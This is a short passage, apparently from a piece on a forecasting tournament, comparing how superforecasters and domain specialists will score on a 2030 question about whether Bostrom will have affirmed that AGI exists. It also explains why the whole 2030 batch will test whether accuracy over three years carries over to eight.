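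The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he has, the specialists will score better by 3.2 bits, and if he hasn't, the superforecasters will score better by 0.12 bits. The whole batch should matter more than that one answer, because it will allow the first check on whether the people who forecast well over three years also did so over eight.
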